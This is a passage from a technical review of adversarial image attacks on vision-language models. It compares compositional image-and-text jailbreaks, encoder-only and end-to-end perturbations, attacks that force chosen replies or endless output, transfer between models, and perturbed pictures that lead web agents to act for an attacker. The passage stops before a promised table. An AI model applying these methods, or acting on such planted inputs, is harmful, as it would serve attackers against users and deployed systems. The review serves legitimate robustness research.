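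Later work is less optimistic. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) found that unlearning in one modality may not carry over to equivalent harmful inputs in the other, and proposed methods to improve the transfer. *Text2VLM* (2025) converted text-only safety tests into a mix of text and images, and found that LLaVA and VILA models refused less often in the mixed format, especially on medical safety. On the other datasets, the models were already bad at refusing harmful requests in plain text. This is a reason to be cautious about the experiments on LLaVA, because a model with weak safety training can answer harmful requests without a sophisticated attack.

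Evidence also suggests that images weaken refusals even when they carry no harmful subject. According to *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), a language model that has learned to refuse harmful text may answer it when the text comes with any image. The paper names the modality gap as a suspected cause and tries to reduce it during the model's first stage of training on images. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) found that, for the same picture and prompt, the safety of the reply depends on which encoder layer supplies the image features. Refusal may therefore depend on whether the visual features resemble those the model was trained on.

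If so, an adversarial image could help a jailbreak both by supplying the harmful subject and by presenting the model with unfamiliar features. The sentence targets in *Jailbreak in Pieces* presumably produced very unusual features but almost no harmful replies, which suggests that unfamiliar features alone aren't enough for a compositional attack. The prompts were vague, so the image had to supply the harmful subject.

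### Compositional attacks on newer models

Most successors to *Jailbreak in Pieces* still split the request between image and text but no longer match embeddings. The attacker therefore doesn't need the encoder, and modern models read text in images and reason about pictures well enough to make embedding matching unnecessary.

*Decompose, Recompose, and Conquer* extends the idea to queries with several images and needs no access to the model's internals. *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) splits a request into clues across text and image, which the model has to combine by reasoning. With a single query per attempt, the attack succeeded 81.82 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and 96.97 per cent on the open Qwen2-VL-72B. Both percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 33, so the test set was probably small, perhaps 33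 or 99 requests. Still, such a high rate on a 72-billion-parameter model shows that the weakness wasn't limited to the first LLaVA.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) takes requests from the HarmBench benchmark and replaces up to four harmful terms in each with placeholders such as $X_1$ and $X_2$. The text is then harmless on its own, and the model can recover the request only by using the image to work out what the placeholders mean. Unlike *Jailbreak in Pieces*, the paper also pairs each attack with a text-only counterpart, so the experiment can separate the effect of the image from that of the wording.

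Adding an image doesn't always weaken a model's refusals, at least when the model runs behind the defences of a deployed product. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) studied harmful requests encoded, for example, as symbolic mathematics or computer code. On five frontier models, adding either an unrelated picture or a picture of the coded text lowered the success rate for every family of attack tested. The image in these attacks doesn't supply a subject missing from the text, so the result doesn't count against the compositional attack.

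## Encoder-only and end-to-end attacks compared directly

An attacker who works from the encoder alone gives up any direct influence on the model's words. To measure what that costs, someone has to run both kinds of attack on the same model. Mei and colleagues did this with VEAttack, which is untargeted and changes a photo until its patch tokens point as far as possible from their original directions:

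$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \cos\big(f(I+\delta),\, f(I)\big)$$

The end-to-end attacks in the comparison are also untargeted. They start from the correct caption or answer $y$ and make it as improbable as they can:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \log p\big(y \mid I+\delta,\, T\big)$$

Besides access to the whole model, they therefore need a correct reply for every photo, which VEAttack does without.

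### Damage to captions and answers

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The caption scores are CIDEr, and the last column is accuracy on TextVQA, which asks questions about writing in photos. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The ensemble combines several end-to-end attacks.

| Attack | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | TextVQA answers |
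|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 77.5 | 37.1 |
| APGD (end-to-end) | 13.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Ensemble (end-to-end) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| VEAttack (encoder only) | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.1 |

VEAttack damages captions more than APGD does and answers slightly less. The ensemble does the most damage in every column.

In principle, an end-to-end attack should do at least as well as VEAttack, because it chooses from the same set of perturbations and optimises against the model's output directly. When APGD does worse on captions, the cause must be its search or its objective. It lowers the probability of particular reference captions, but the model can often produce a caption with much the same meaning in other words. In the published examples, captions after APGD still contain parts of the original scene, such as "running" or "in the water", while captions after VEAttack describe a different subject, such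 as food or a game controller.

The attacks may not all have used the same budget. VEAttack's scores are for 4/255, but Mei and colleagues list no budget beside the end-to-end scores. APGD's budget was probably also 4/255, because its COCO score reappears in another of their experiments that used 4/255. The ensemble's budget can't be checked this way, but it was probably no larger than VEAttack's, because the study follows earlier work that used 2/255 and 4/255.

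APGD also does more damage than VEAttack on two other sets of questions. It cuts accuracy on VQAv2, the standard set of questions about photos, from 74.5 to 25.3 per cent, while VEAttack cuts it to 38.4. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, APGD cuts accuracy from 58.9 to 14.6 per cent, and VEAttack cuts it to 21.9.

One likely reason is that a model can answer many questions without accurate information from the image. In their follow-up paper on PA-Attack, Mei and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked about the colour of a zebra and may say "black and white" whatever the encoder outputs. An encoder-only attack can do little to change such guesses. An end-to-end attack includes the correct answer in its objective, so it can push the model away from that answer even when the model would have guessed it.

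Mei and colleagues looked for a related effect inside LLaVA. When the model wrote captions, the average attention from its output words was 0.10 to the image tokens and 0.35 to the instruction tokens. When it answered questions, the averages were 0.08 and 0.47. The shift is in the expected direction, but the change for image tokens is small, and average attention is a rough measure of how much the model depends on the image.

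### What the hours measure

On COCO, VEAttack took 8.5 hours on one A6000 graphics card, compared with 25.5 hours for APGD and 41.9 for the ensemble. On TextVQA, the times were 6.7, 22.7 and 37.8 hours. Mei and colleagues estimated the end-to-end attacks' times on the full datasets by running them on a subset of the photos and scaling up.

VEAttack's 8.5 hours also seems to be scaled up from a smaller run. A separate set of timings lists 51 minutes 38 seconds for VEAttack on COCO and 49 minutes 59 seconds on Flickr30k. If those runs covered the study's usual 500 photos, scaling them to the standard test sets of 5,000 and 1,000 photos gives 8.6 and 1.7 hours, almost exactly the published figures. The ratios between attacks should still be about right. If the published times were scaled up this way, VEAttack needs about 6 seconds per COCO photo, APGD 18 and the ensemble 30.

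With a budget of 4/255 and 100 steps, VEAttack is 3 times as fast as APGD and about 5 times as fast as the ensemble. The paper claims an 8-fold saving over the ensemble, but that figure fits a different run, with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps, which took 5.3 hours on COCO and lowered the caption score to 5.5. Using fewer steps could save more time, since 10 are enough to cut performance by 84.4 per cent.

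Mei and colleagues tested whether access to the language model would improve the encoder-only attack. They added a loss on all the language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes between its input and its output. At 4/255, the COCO score rose from 7.1 to 7.3 and the Flickr30k score fell from 6.3 to 5.4; lower scores are better for the attacker. The run time rose from under an hour to more than three. Gradients through the language model therefore add very little to a good encoder attack when the goal is to ruin captions. The experiment didn't include question answering, where the end-to-end attacks have their advantage.

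### Which vectors to disturb, and how to measure the change

The theory predicted that an attack on the class token would disturb LLaVA less than one on the patch tokens. The difference is large, though smaller than the estimated ratio of 0.125 might suggest:

| Vectors in the objective | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 43.6 | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
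| Class token and patch tokens | 22.0 | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens only | 10.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

POPE tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a photo, and LLaVA scores 84.5 on it without an attack. LLaVA discards the class token, but attacking that token alone still removes 78 per cent of the COCO caption score. Adding the class token to the patch-token objective weakens the attack, presumably because some of the limited pixel budget then goes to changing the discarded token.

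The distance measure matters at least as much as the choice of token. An attack on the patch tokens that used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity left a COCO score of 39.6 at 4/255, which is worse for the attacker than the class-token attack with cosine similarity. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance lets the search concentrate on a few dimensions, to which the projector may be insensitive. An encoder-only attack can fail because of a detail in its objective, so a weak result from one such attack is poor evidence that the encoder gives the attacker little control.

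The preference for patch tokens may also be specific to models like LLaVA. MiniGPT-4's Q-Former can use the class token too. In the study's MiniGPT-4 table, the class-token attack at 8/255 left a lower caption score than VEAttack, 5.4 against 10.0. In the accompanying text, VEAttack's score is 13.7 and it beats the other attacks, so the table, the text or both are wrong.

### Stronger and costlier attacks on the encoder

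VT-Attack, which Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Break the Visual Perception*, also disturbs the visual tokens. According to Mei and colleagues, it uses text from the model's own captions as well, so the attacker needs somewhat more than the encoder. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 4/255, it lowered LLaVA's COCO score to 12.2 and its TextVQA accuracy to 10.0 per cent. It took about 65 hours on COCO, longer than the end-to-end ensemble, because running ten times as many steps outweighed the time saved by leaving out the language model.

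Surprisingly, VT-Attack reduced accuracy on VQAv2 to 21.4 per cent, below APGD's 25.3, without using the correct answers. The language model's ability to guess well therefore doesn't set a firm limit on how far encoder-only attacks can lower accuracy. Perhaps the visual features had become so strange that the model stopped giving usable short answers, but the study doesn't test this. At 2/255 the advantage vanished, and VT-Attack left 53.6 per cent accuracy against 42.9 for VEAttack.

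PA-Attack changes what the search aims for. VEAttack only moves away from the original photo, and Mei and colleagues found that a few patch tokens then absorb most of the change. PA-Attack gives the search a destination as well. The attacker runs 3,000 unrelated photos through the encoder, sorts their features into 20 groups and averages each group into a "prototype". The attack picks the prototype least like the photo and maximises

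$$\sum_j w_j\,\big[\cos(z'_j,\, p_j) - \cos(z'_j,\, z_j)\big]$$

where $z_j$ is a patch token of the original photo, $z'_j$ the same token after the change and $p_j$ the matching token of the prototype. The weight $w_j$ is larger for patches to which the class token pays more attention. Since attention shifts as the photo changes, the attack recomputes the weights after 50 steps and then runs 100 more.

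At 4/255, VEAttack lowered LLaVA's COCO score to 4.1, its TextVQA accuracy to 5.1 per cent and its VQAv2 accuracy to 32.5 per cent. On TextVQA, this encoder-only attack lowered accuracy more than APGD did, but less than the ensemble, which reduced it to 0.0. Part of the gain comes from a longer search, because VEAttack ran for 100 steps. In an ablation on TextVQA, 50 extra steps without any of the new components raised the loss of accuracy from 72.8 to 77.9 per cent, and the complete method raised it to 86.3.

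The attack worked almost as well with target prototypes made from scanned documents or science diagrams as with ones made from ordinary photos. But a target close to the original image weakened the attack, because the two terms of the objective then conflict. When the target was the most similar photo in the collection, the average reduction across three datasets was 61.4 per cent, down from 78.1 per cent without a target.

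Mei and colleagues also tested two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, with twice the budget and 300 steps. PA-Attack reduced scores by 38.0 per cent on average and VEAttack by 33.4. On RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 57.0 per cent. These reductions are about half as large as those on LLaVA-1.5, though the benchmarks differ and some are easier to answer correctly by guessing. Without an end-to-end attack on the same models, we can't tell whether they resist image perturbations in general or only those computed on the encoder.

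### Forcing an exact reply

All the scores so far measure damage. The end-to-end attack has a much clearer advantage when the attacker wants to choose what the model says. As the hidden commands in *Jailbreak in Pieces* showed, an embedding match gives at most the reply that the target picture would get. If the attacker wants the model to answer "Describe this image" with only the name of a conference, a picture of the written name would probably produce something like "The image shows the words ..." instead.

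In *Image Hijacks* (2023), an early demonstration of end-to-end attacks, Bailey, Ong and colleagues optimised images against the output of LLaVA, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of behaviour these images produced: a chosen output, a jailbreak, a leak of the conversation's context, and disinformation. Most of these have no obvious picture for an encoder-only attacker to match.

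More recent evidence comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack maximises the probability of a complete target text. Ordinary projected gradient descent failed to produce exact texts from LLaVA in their first trials. They suspected that the abrupt projection step was disrupting the search. So they removed it by writing each pixel of the altered image as

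$$x' = \underline{x} + s(z)\,(\overline{x} - \underline{x})$$

Here $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lowest and highest pixel values the budget allows, and $s$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number $z$ into one between 0 and 1. So the search can change $z$ freely, and the pixel always stays in range. The attack also uses momentum, so each step depends partly on the gradients from earlier steps.

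On the open model Phi-3, the version without either change succeeded 71 per cent of the time and needed 104 steps on average. With both changes, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time in 26 steps. Since better optimisation made such a large difference, results from APGD alone may not represent end-to-end attacks in general.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues combined 5 prompts, 10 photos and 10 target texts unrelated to the photos, for 500 attempts per model. Success rates for individual prompts ranged from 78 to 100 per cent on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL, and averaged about 90 per cent. These results call for some caution because the paper doesn't list the budget for this test, and the figures for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, which looks like a copying error.

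The same method can produce whole kinds of behaviour. At a budget of 4/255, the success rates in per cent were:

| Behaviour | No attack, all models | LLaVA | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3 | DeepSeek-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies that a visible object is present | 0.3–6.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.0–0.6 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Switches from answering a question to captioning | 32.0–42.0 | 66.9 | 74.3 | 86.9 | 79.6 |

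The last row is the least impressive because an answer and a caption can overlap a good deal, and the judge, GPT-4o, counted a third or more of the replies as successes before any attack.

Embedding matching could plausibly achieve the first of these, since a photo with the object removed has its own embedding. It might achieve the second if the attacker matched a picture that the model refuses to discuss. The attack that keeps a model writing is harder to imitate with embedding matching. Wang and colleagues tried to delay the token that ends a reply until the model had produced at least 10,000 tokens. At 4/255, more than 70 per cent of attempts reached that length, and the average response time grew by a factor of more than 200 on DeepSeek-VL and 400 on the other three models. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, the hidden command to never stop writing was much less reliable at an ordinary temperature.

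Wang and colleagues report that, even with full access to the model, the attack becomes harder as the target text gets longer. They also report that the altered images transfer poorly to models with a different architecture.

### One image for many tasks and questions

Encoder-only images are the same for every task, so Mei and colleagues tested whether APGD's images also cope with a change of task. Each APGD row in the table shows the task for which they computed the images, and each column the task on which they tested LLaVA-1.5-7B:

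| Attack | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD for captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD for VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD for OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack, no task | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

VEAttack does more damage than APGD when APGD's images are tested on a different task from the one they were computed for. The gap depends on the original task. APGD images computed for captions remain quite effective against questions, coming within 4 points of VEAttack on OK-VQA, but those computed for VQAv2 leave half of the caption score intact. This makes sense because a caption can draw on the whole scene, while a question such as "What colour is the car?" concerns one part of it.

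An end-to-end attacker could reduce this disadvantage by optimising for several tasks at once, which Mei and colleagues didn't try. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with prompts instead of tasks, optimising each image against hundreds of harmful requests at once, and the images then jailbroke the attacked model on requests that weren't used in the optimisation. The attacker has to collect the prompts and replies in advance.

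Images from the Manipulation Attack sometimes still work when the question is reworded, even without such preparation. After the attack, LLaVA named Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web and gave the same wrong answer when asked for the Web's "father". Wang and colleagues show three such pairs of questions at 16/255, but these are hand-picked and don't establish a success rate. In one pair, the forced answer is that Joe Biden is the US president in 2025, which a model trained in 2023 might have said anyway.

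### Image jailbreaks that work on one model only

The end-to-end attack is much harder to reuse on a different model. Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open vision-language models, most of them from the Prismatic family, which combines different encoders, language models and training data. For each attack, they searched for an image that maximized the probability of harmful and useful replies to harmful requests. They don't describe a limit on how much the pixels could change. They used Claude 3 Opus to score the replies.

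Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, usually within 500 steps, but none worked on any other model. This held whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not their language models had safety training. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others, and the search took no longer than it did for a single model.

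Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases, where the attacked model and the victim had started from identical parts:

- When the victim's training added one or two datasets to the same base, its score for harmful and helpful replies rose from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60. The attacked model's score was about 87.5.
- When the victim was a later checkpoint of the attacked model, success faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40 per cent, against roughly 30 without an attack.
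- When the victim's projector had first trained alone, before joint training with the language model, the image didn't transfer at all.

Transfer became strong only when the attack targeted eight close relatives of the victim together, and even that failed for the victim whose projector had been trained alone. The paper concludes that how the encoder's output enters the language model is critical to transfer.

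Two Prismatic models with the same frozen encoder compute the same visual features from a jailbreak image, so when the attack fails to transfer between them, the failure must occur after the encoder. The image's features apparently trigger the jailbreak only with a particular projector and language model. Embedding matching instead targets the features of a real picture, which every model built on that encoder has learned to describe, so it should survive a change of projector or language model much better. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't run an embedding match on the same pairs of models, so nobody has tested this explanation under equal conditions. Their survey of earlier work does, however, list the attack of Zhao and colleagues as transferable and *Image Hijacks*, which had tried optimising against two models together, as not transferable.

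They also point to the size of the search space as an explanation. Their images have 786,432 pixel values with 256 settings each, allowing far more possibilities than the 20 or so tokens of a typical text jailbreak. A search over that many possibilities can find an image tailored to the exact models it is run on. This would explain why eight models are as easy to jailbreak as one. It would also suggest that an attacker should constrain the search, for example by matching a natural embedding.

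Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported image jailbreaks that transferred to several open models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the study counted any reply that didn't begin with a standard refusal as a success, even if it was nonsense. It also gave no success rates for the same requests without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues removed the image from the published example of transfer to LLaVA, the model wrote nearly the same harmful reply. They say they failed to find transferable jailbreaks "despite serious efforts", but don't claim that none exist.

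A later paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), investigated this puzzle on the same Prismatic models. It adapted a well-known method for finding jailbreak suffixes, short strings of text added to a request, and found that these do transfer between models. They transferred best between models whose language models came from the same family. The paper explains that all these models share text as an input, while an image acts more like a direct change to a model's internal activations, which each model organises differently.

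The argument fits jailbreak images computed end to end. It fits embedding matching less well, because models that use the same CLIP encoder share its embedding space, much as they share a language. For these models, a natural CLIP embedding is more like a common input than an internal activation specific to one model. Under this argument, embedding matching should still have trouble when the victim has a different encoder.

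### Two routes into a web agent

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in a more practical setting. It tested agents, which are language models that look at web pages and take actions for a user, such as finding a product and adding it to the basket. The test set has 200 adversarial tasks on simulated classified-ad, shopping and forum sites. The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can alter only one picture of their own, within a perturbation budget of 16/256. The picture fills less than 5 per cent of the page. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

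Many agents use a small open captioning model to describe the pictures on a page, and pass the captions to a larger commercial model along with a screenshot. The first attack goes end to end through that captioner and maximises the probability of the attacker's text. The second needs no access to any part of the agent. It perturbs the picture against four CLIP encoders together, raising the cosine with a target phrase and lowering the cosine with a phrase for what the picture really shows:

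$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; \sum_{k=1}^{4} \Big[\cos\big(f_k(I+\delta),\, g_k(t^*)\big) - \cos\big(f_k(I+\delta),\, g_k(t^-)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_k$ and $g_k$ are the image and text encoders of the $k$-th CLIP model, $t^*$ is the target phrase and $t^-$ the phrase to avoid. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, making the decisions, the results were:

| Attack | Source of captions | Captions that serve the attacker | Attack success |
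|---|---|---|---|
| Through the captioner | open captioning model | 92% | 31% |
| On CLIP encoders | GPT-4o itself | 38% | 19% |
| On CLIP encoders | no captions | – | 10% |

The two attacks can plant very different texts. By attacking the captioner, Wu and colleagues could make the agent read whole paragraphs of instructions, or a false claim about a price or a seller's name, in words that no ordinary caption would contain. The CLIP attack uses short descriptions of things one could photograph, such as an object in another colour. Either attack can make the agent choose the wrong chair, but only the captioner attack can make it post a comment first without mentioning it.

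When a caption did serve the attacker's purpose, the CLIP attack achieved the attacker's goal about half the time (19 out of 38), compared with about a third for the captioner attack (31 out of 92). The CLIP attack probably produced such captions mostly on the easier tasks, where misidentifying an object is enough, so the difference doesn't show that plain descriptions work better on GPT-4o than instructions do.

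The gap between 31 and 19 per cent also reflects differences in both precision and access to the target model. The captioner attack had the weights of the model it attacked, while the CLIP attack had to transfer to a commercial model whose encoder is unknown. Wu and colleagues didn't include a fair test of precision alone, which would compare an end-to-end attack on the captioner with an embedding match on the captioner's own encoder. The captioner attack avoids the transfer problem because its perturbation never has to work on GPT-4o. The captioner turns it into text, and GPT-4o reads text from any source. When the attacker could write the text directly on the page, success was 40 per cent, not far above the 31 per cent for the altered picture.

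Without captions, the CLIP attack has to affect how GPT-4o reads a full screenshot in which the picture is small. Wu and colleagues tested this in a simplified task with four pictures on a blank page. The attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time when the altered picture was fairly large and no text described the original. The success rate fell to 13 per cent when the picture was small, the page was large and a text description of the original appeared beside it.

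## Transfer to open models with a different encoder

The web-agent experiment couldn't show how much the CLIP attack lost by having to work on an unknown encoder. Open models are easier to study, because researchers know which encoder each one contains. For an image $I$, a prompt $T$ and a correct reply $y$, Zhang and colleagues define transfer from a surrogate encoder $S$ to a victim $V$ in *Grounding-Driven Attack* as

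$$\mathcal{T}(S \to V;\, I, T, y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,L_V(M_V(f_V(I+\delta)),\,T) \neq y\,\big]$$

The attacker computes $\delta$ on $S$, and the subscript $V$ marks the victim's own encoder, projector and language model. The value is 1 if the reply is wrong and 0 if it is right. It can be 1 only if both of Zhang and colleagues' conditions for transfer hold. First, $\delta$ must change the output of $f_V$, which they call cross-encoder transferability. Second, that change must persist through $M_V$ and $L_V$, which they call encoder-to-model transferability.

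This definition is untargeted, so a high rate of transfer doesn't show that the attacker could have chosen the reply.

### One encoder, several language models

In the June 2026 revision of their study, Kim and colleagues tested encoder-to-model transferability alone by keeping the encoder and changing the language model. They used universal perturbations, which are single patterns that the attacker adds to every image. They optimised each pattern on 200,000 ImageNet photos with a budget of 16/255.

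To choose a target inside the encoder, Kim and colleagues attacked one component at a time and compared the language model's final internal state with and without the perturbation. On LLaVA-1.5, attacking the values in the middle layers lowered the cosine similarity between the two states to 0.41. Attacking the values in all layers at once left it at 0.98, even though that includes the middle layers. They think the wider objective dilutes the attack. Presumably the search can then raise the objective's average by changing layers that hardly affect the language model. For CLIP, they chose layers 14 to 17 of 24.

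One pattern computed on the 336-pixel CLIP encoder cut accuracy on VQAv2 from 80.0 to 0.3 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 56.6 to 2.1 per cent for the original LLaVA. A second pattern, computed on EVA-CLIP, substantially changed the meaning of 99.1 per cent of InstructBLIP's captions and 97.7 per cent of MiniGPT-4's, although the two systems use different language models. MiniGPT-4's figure overstates the attack's effect, because two of its captions for the same clean photo differed that much 35 per cent of the time.

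An accuracy of 0.3 per cent is far worse than guessing, since many VQAv2 questions need only a yes or a no. The LLaVA models had stopped giving usable answers and often repeated meaningless phrases. The attack is very strong, but it does not make the models give answers the attacker has chosen.

The jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder, but those images had to elicit one particular kind of reply. Features as damaged as those Kim and colleagues produced seem to disrupt the output of any language model that receives them, so encoder-to-model transferability is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who only wants to do damage.

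Targeting the middle layers helps less with other encoders. On LLaVA-1.5, a universal pattern aimed at the encoder's final output left accuracy at 72.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for the middle-layer pattern. On Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own encoder, the final-output pattern left accuracy at 45.7 per cent and the middle-layer pattern at 42.8 per cent. Kim and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each encoder and claim transfer only between models that share an encoder.

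### Where the encoder looks and where the model looks

To find out why attacks fail to transfer, Zhang and colleagues scored every image patch by its importance to each of two models, took the top fifth for each, and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. For CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA the result was 0.112. Two sets of that size chosen at random would give about 0.111, because on average they would share 4 per cent of all patches and together cover 36 per cent. So by this measure, knowing which patches are important to CLIP does not help an attacker predict which are important to LLaVA.

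LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP ViT-L/14, so a different encoder can't be the main reason for this mismatch. The mismatch more likely arises because the encoder's importance map shows what goes into its summary of the image, while LLaVA's map shows which patches the language model uses as it writes.

A map that takes the caption into account agrees better with LLaVA. Grad-ECLIP, an existing method for explaining CLIP's decisions, scores each patch by its contribution to the cosine similarity between the image and a caption. With this map, the overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223, so the two top fifths share about 36 per cent of their patches instead of 20. Zhang and colleagues also covered parts of photos and counted how many keywords remained in the new captions. Covering the patches that Grad-ECLIP selected removed more keywords than covering the same share at random. Any map that finds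 the object named in the caption should also do better than chance here, so the result supports the choice of target but does not show that Grad-ECLIP is especially good at finding it.

The earlier VT-Attack mostly misses these regions. The patches whose features it changes most had an overlap of 0.130 with the top fifth on the caption map, barely above chance. In the published examples, much of the change is in the background, and large parts of a dog or a face are nearly unchanged.

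### Spending the pixel budget on the object

The Grounding-Driven Attack starts by having GPT-4o describe the photo in a short sentence. BLIP-2's captions work equally well, so the attacker doesn't need a commercial model for this step. Grad-ECLIP then turns the sentence into a relevance value $m_{ij}$ for every pixel. For an image of $R$ by $R$ pixels, the attack sets a separate limit for each one:

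$$\epsilon_{ij} = r\,\epsilon + \frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}}\,(1-r)\,\epsilon R^2$$

Every pixel gets the basic share $r\epsilon$, and the rest of the budget goes to pixels in proportion to their relevance. Within these limits, the search tries to do three things on the surrogate:

- lower the cosine between the image embedding and the caption's embedding;
- turn all the encoder's output vectors, including the class token, away from their original directions;
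- for each noun phrase in the caption, such as "a brown dog", turn the matching patch tokens away from the average of their clean features.

To measure success, Zhang and colleagues showed a judge model the clean photo and the caption that the victim had written for the altered one. The attack succeeded if the judge decided that the caption couldn't reasonably describe the photo. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the success rates on photos from Flickr30k were as follows, in per cent:

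| Victim | Its encoder | Grounding-Driven Attack | VT-Attack | End-to-end attack on BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 55.4 | 46.0 | 28.4 |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own Vision Transformer | 39.0 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6 | 27.6 | 84.4 |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2 | 28.2 | 23.2 |

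The gap between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues list both as using the surrogate's encoder. But LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version, which has its own weights. If the attacker used the ordinary version, LLaVA's encoder was similar but not identical to the surrogate, and even that small difference eliminated nearly half of the successes.

This attack limits the average change per pixel to 8/255, while the others apply that limit to every pixel. Zhang and colleagues give $r = 0.2$ as their default, but their main results match those they list for $r = 0.4$. At 0.4, a background pixel may change by about 3 steps. If the relevant region filled a fifth of the picture and the change were spread evenly across it, its pixels could change by about 27 steps. By standard measures of image quality, the altered images are as close to the originals as VT-Attack's are,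 but these measures average over the whole picture and could miss a visible change to the dog.

When Zhang and colleagues gave every pixel the same limit, their attack succeeded on 48.8 per cent of photos on LLaVA, 31.2 on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4 on InternVL3. VT-Attack's rates were 46.0, 31.4 and 31.6 respectively. The new objective therefore adds little under equal limits, and most of the advantage over VT-Attack comes from allowing larger changes to the object.

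### How wrong are the captions?

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the judge rejects captions of clean photos, and some of the 39 to 55 per cent may be ordinary mistakes. Assuming no attack improves the captions, the results for the weakest attacks they tested imply that the judge rejects at most about 16 per cent of clean captions for LLaVA, 19 for Qwen2.5-VL and 13 for InternVL3. So the attack clearly has an effect, but it is a fair amount smaller than the raw rates.

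On OpenFlamingo, where nearly every caption is wrong, the attack lowers the average cosine between the new captions and the clean photos by 0.129. The average falls by 0.018 on LLaVA, 0.015 on InternVL3 and 0.012 on Qwen2.5-VL. If a completely unrelated caption lowers the cosine by about 0.129 on these three models too, their drops are equivalent to 14, 12 and 9 per cent of captions becoming unrelated to the photo. Many of the captions that the judge rejected must have kept much of the original scene.

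These results offer little help to an attacker who wants the model to describe specific content, such as "a red sports car". Zhang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. Their objective moves the patches away from "dog" without specifying a replacement, so it would need a new term that moves them towards chosen content. V-Attack replaced objects in captions from InternVL and DeepSeek-VL, but it used three CLIP surrogates and twice the budget.

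The results for questions about text in photos are less informative. The study defines success on this task as turning a right answer into a wrong one, yet its table lists a success rate for clean photos of 51.2 per cent on LLaVA and 19.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. The figures therefore look like plain error rates. The Grounding-Driven Attack raised them to 64.2 and 58.4. On Qwen2.5-VL, all eight attacks tested ended between 52.8 and 58.4, including those that did poorly on captions. Because the choice of attack made so little difference, the noise itself may be making small letters hard to read. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

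### Changing the surrogate

The success rate depends more on the surrogate than on the attack. On LLaVA, the Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded on 55.4 per cent of photos with CLIP ViT-L/14 as its surrogate and 36.6 per cent with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16. The rate was 34.2 per cent with SigLIP, which was also trained to match images with text, and 19.6 per cent with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The DINOv2 rate is only slightly above the most that ordinary mistakes could account for.

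LLaVA's early resistance to transferred images fits this pattern, because most of that resistance disappeared once the attacker used LLaVA's own encoder. These results and the universal perturbations indicate that, at least for untargeted attacks, most of the difficulty is in transferring a perturbation between encoders. Damaging the features usually damages the reply, but a perturbation made for one encoder often does little damage to another encoder's features.

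### Robust encoders make better surrogates

Mei and colleagues found a way to strengthen a transferred attack without changing its objective. They ran VEAttack on ordinary CLIP and on two adversarially trained versions, TeCoA and FARE, both trained against changes of up to 4/255. Adversarial training uses altered images to teach an encoder to give stable outputs for them, and developers use it mainly as a defense.

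The table shows CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photos. Each row after the first gives the encoder that Mei and colleagues attacked, and each column gives the victim. The budget was 8/255 for the three versions of LLaVA-1.5 and 16/255 for the other models.

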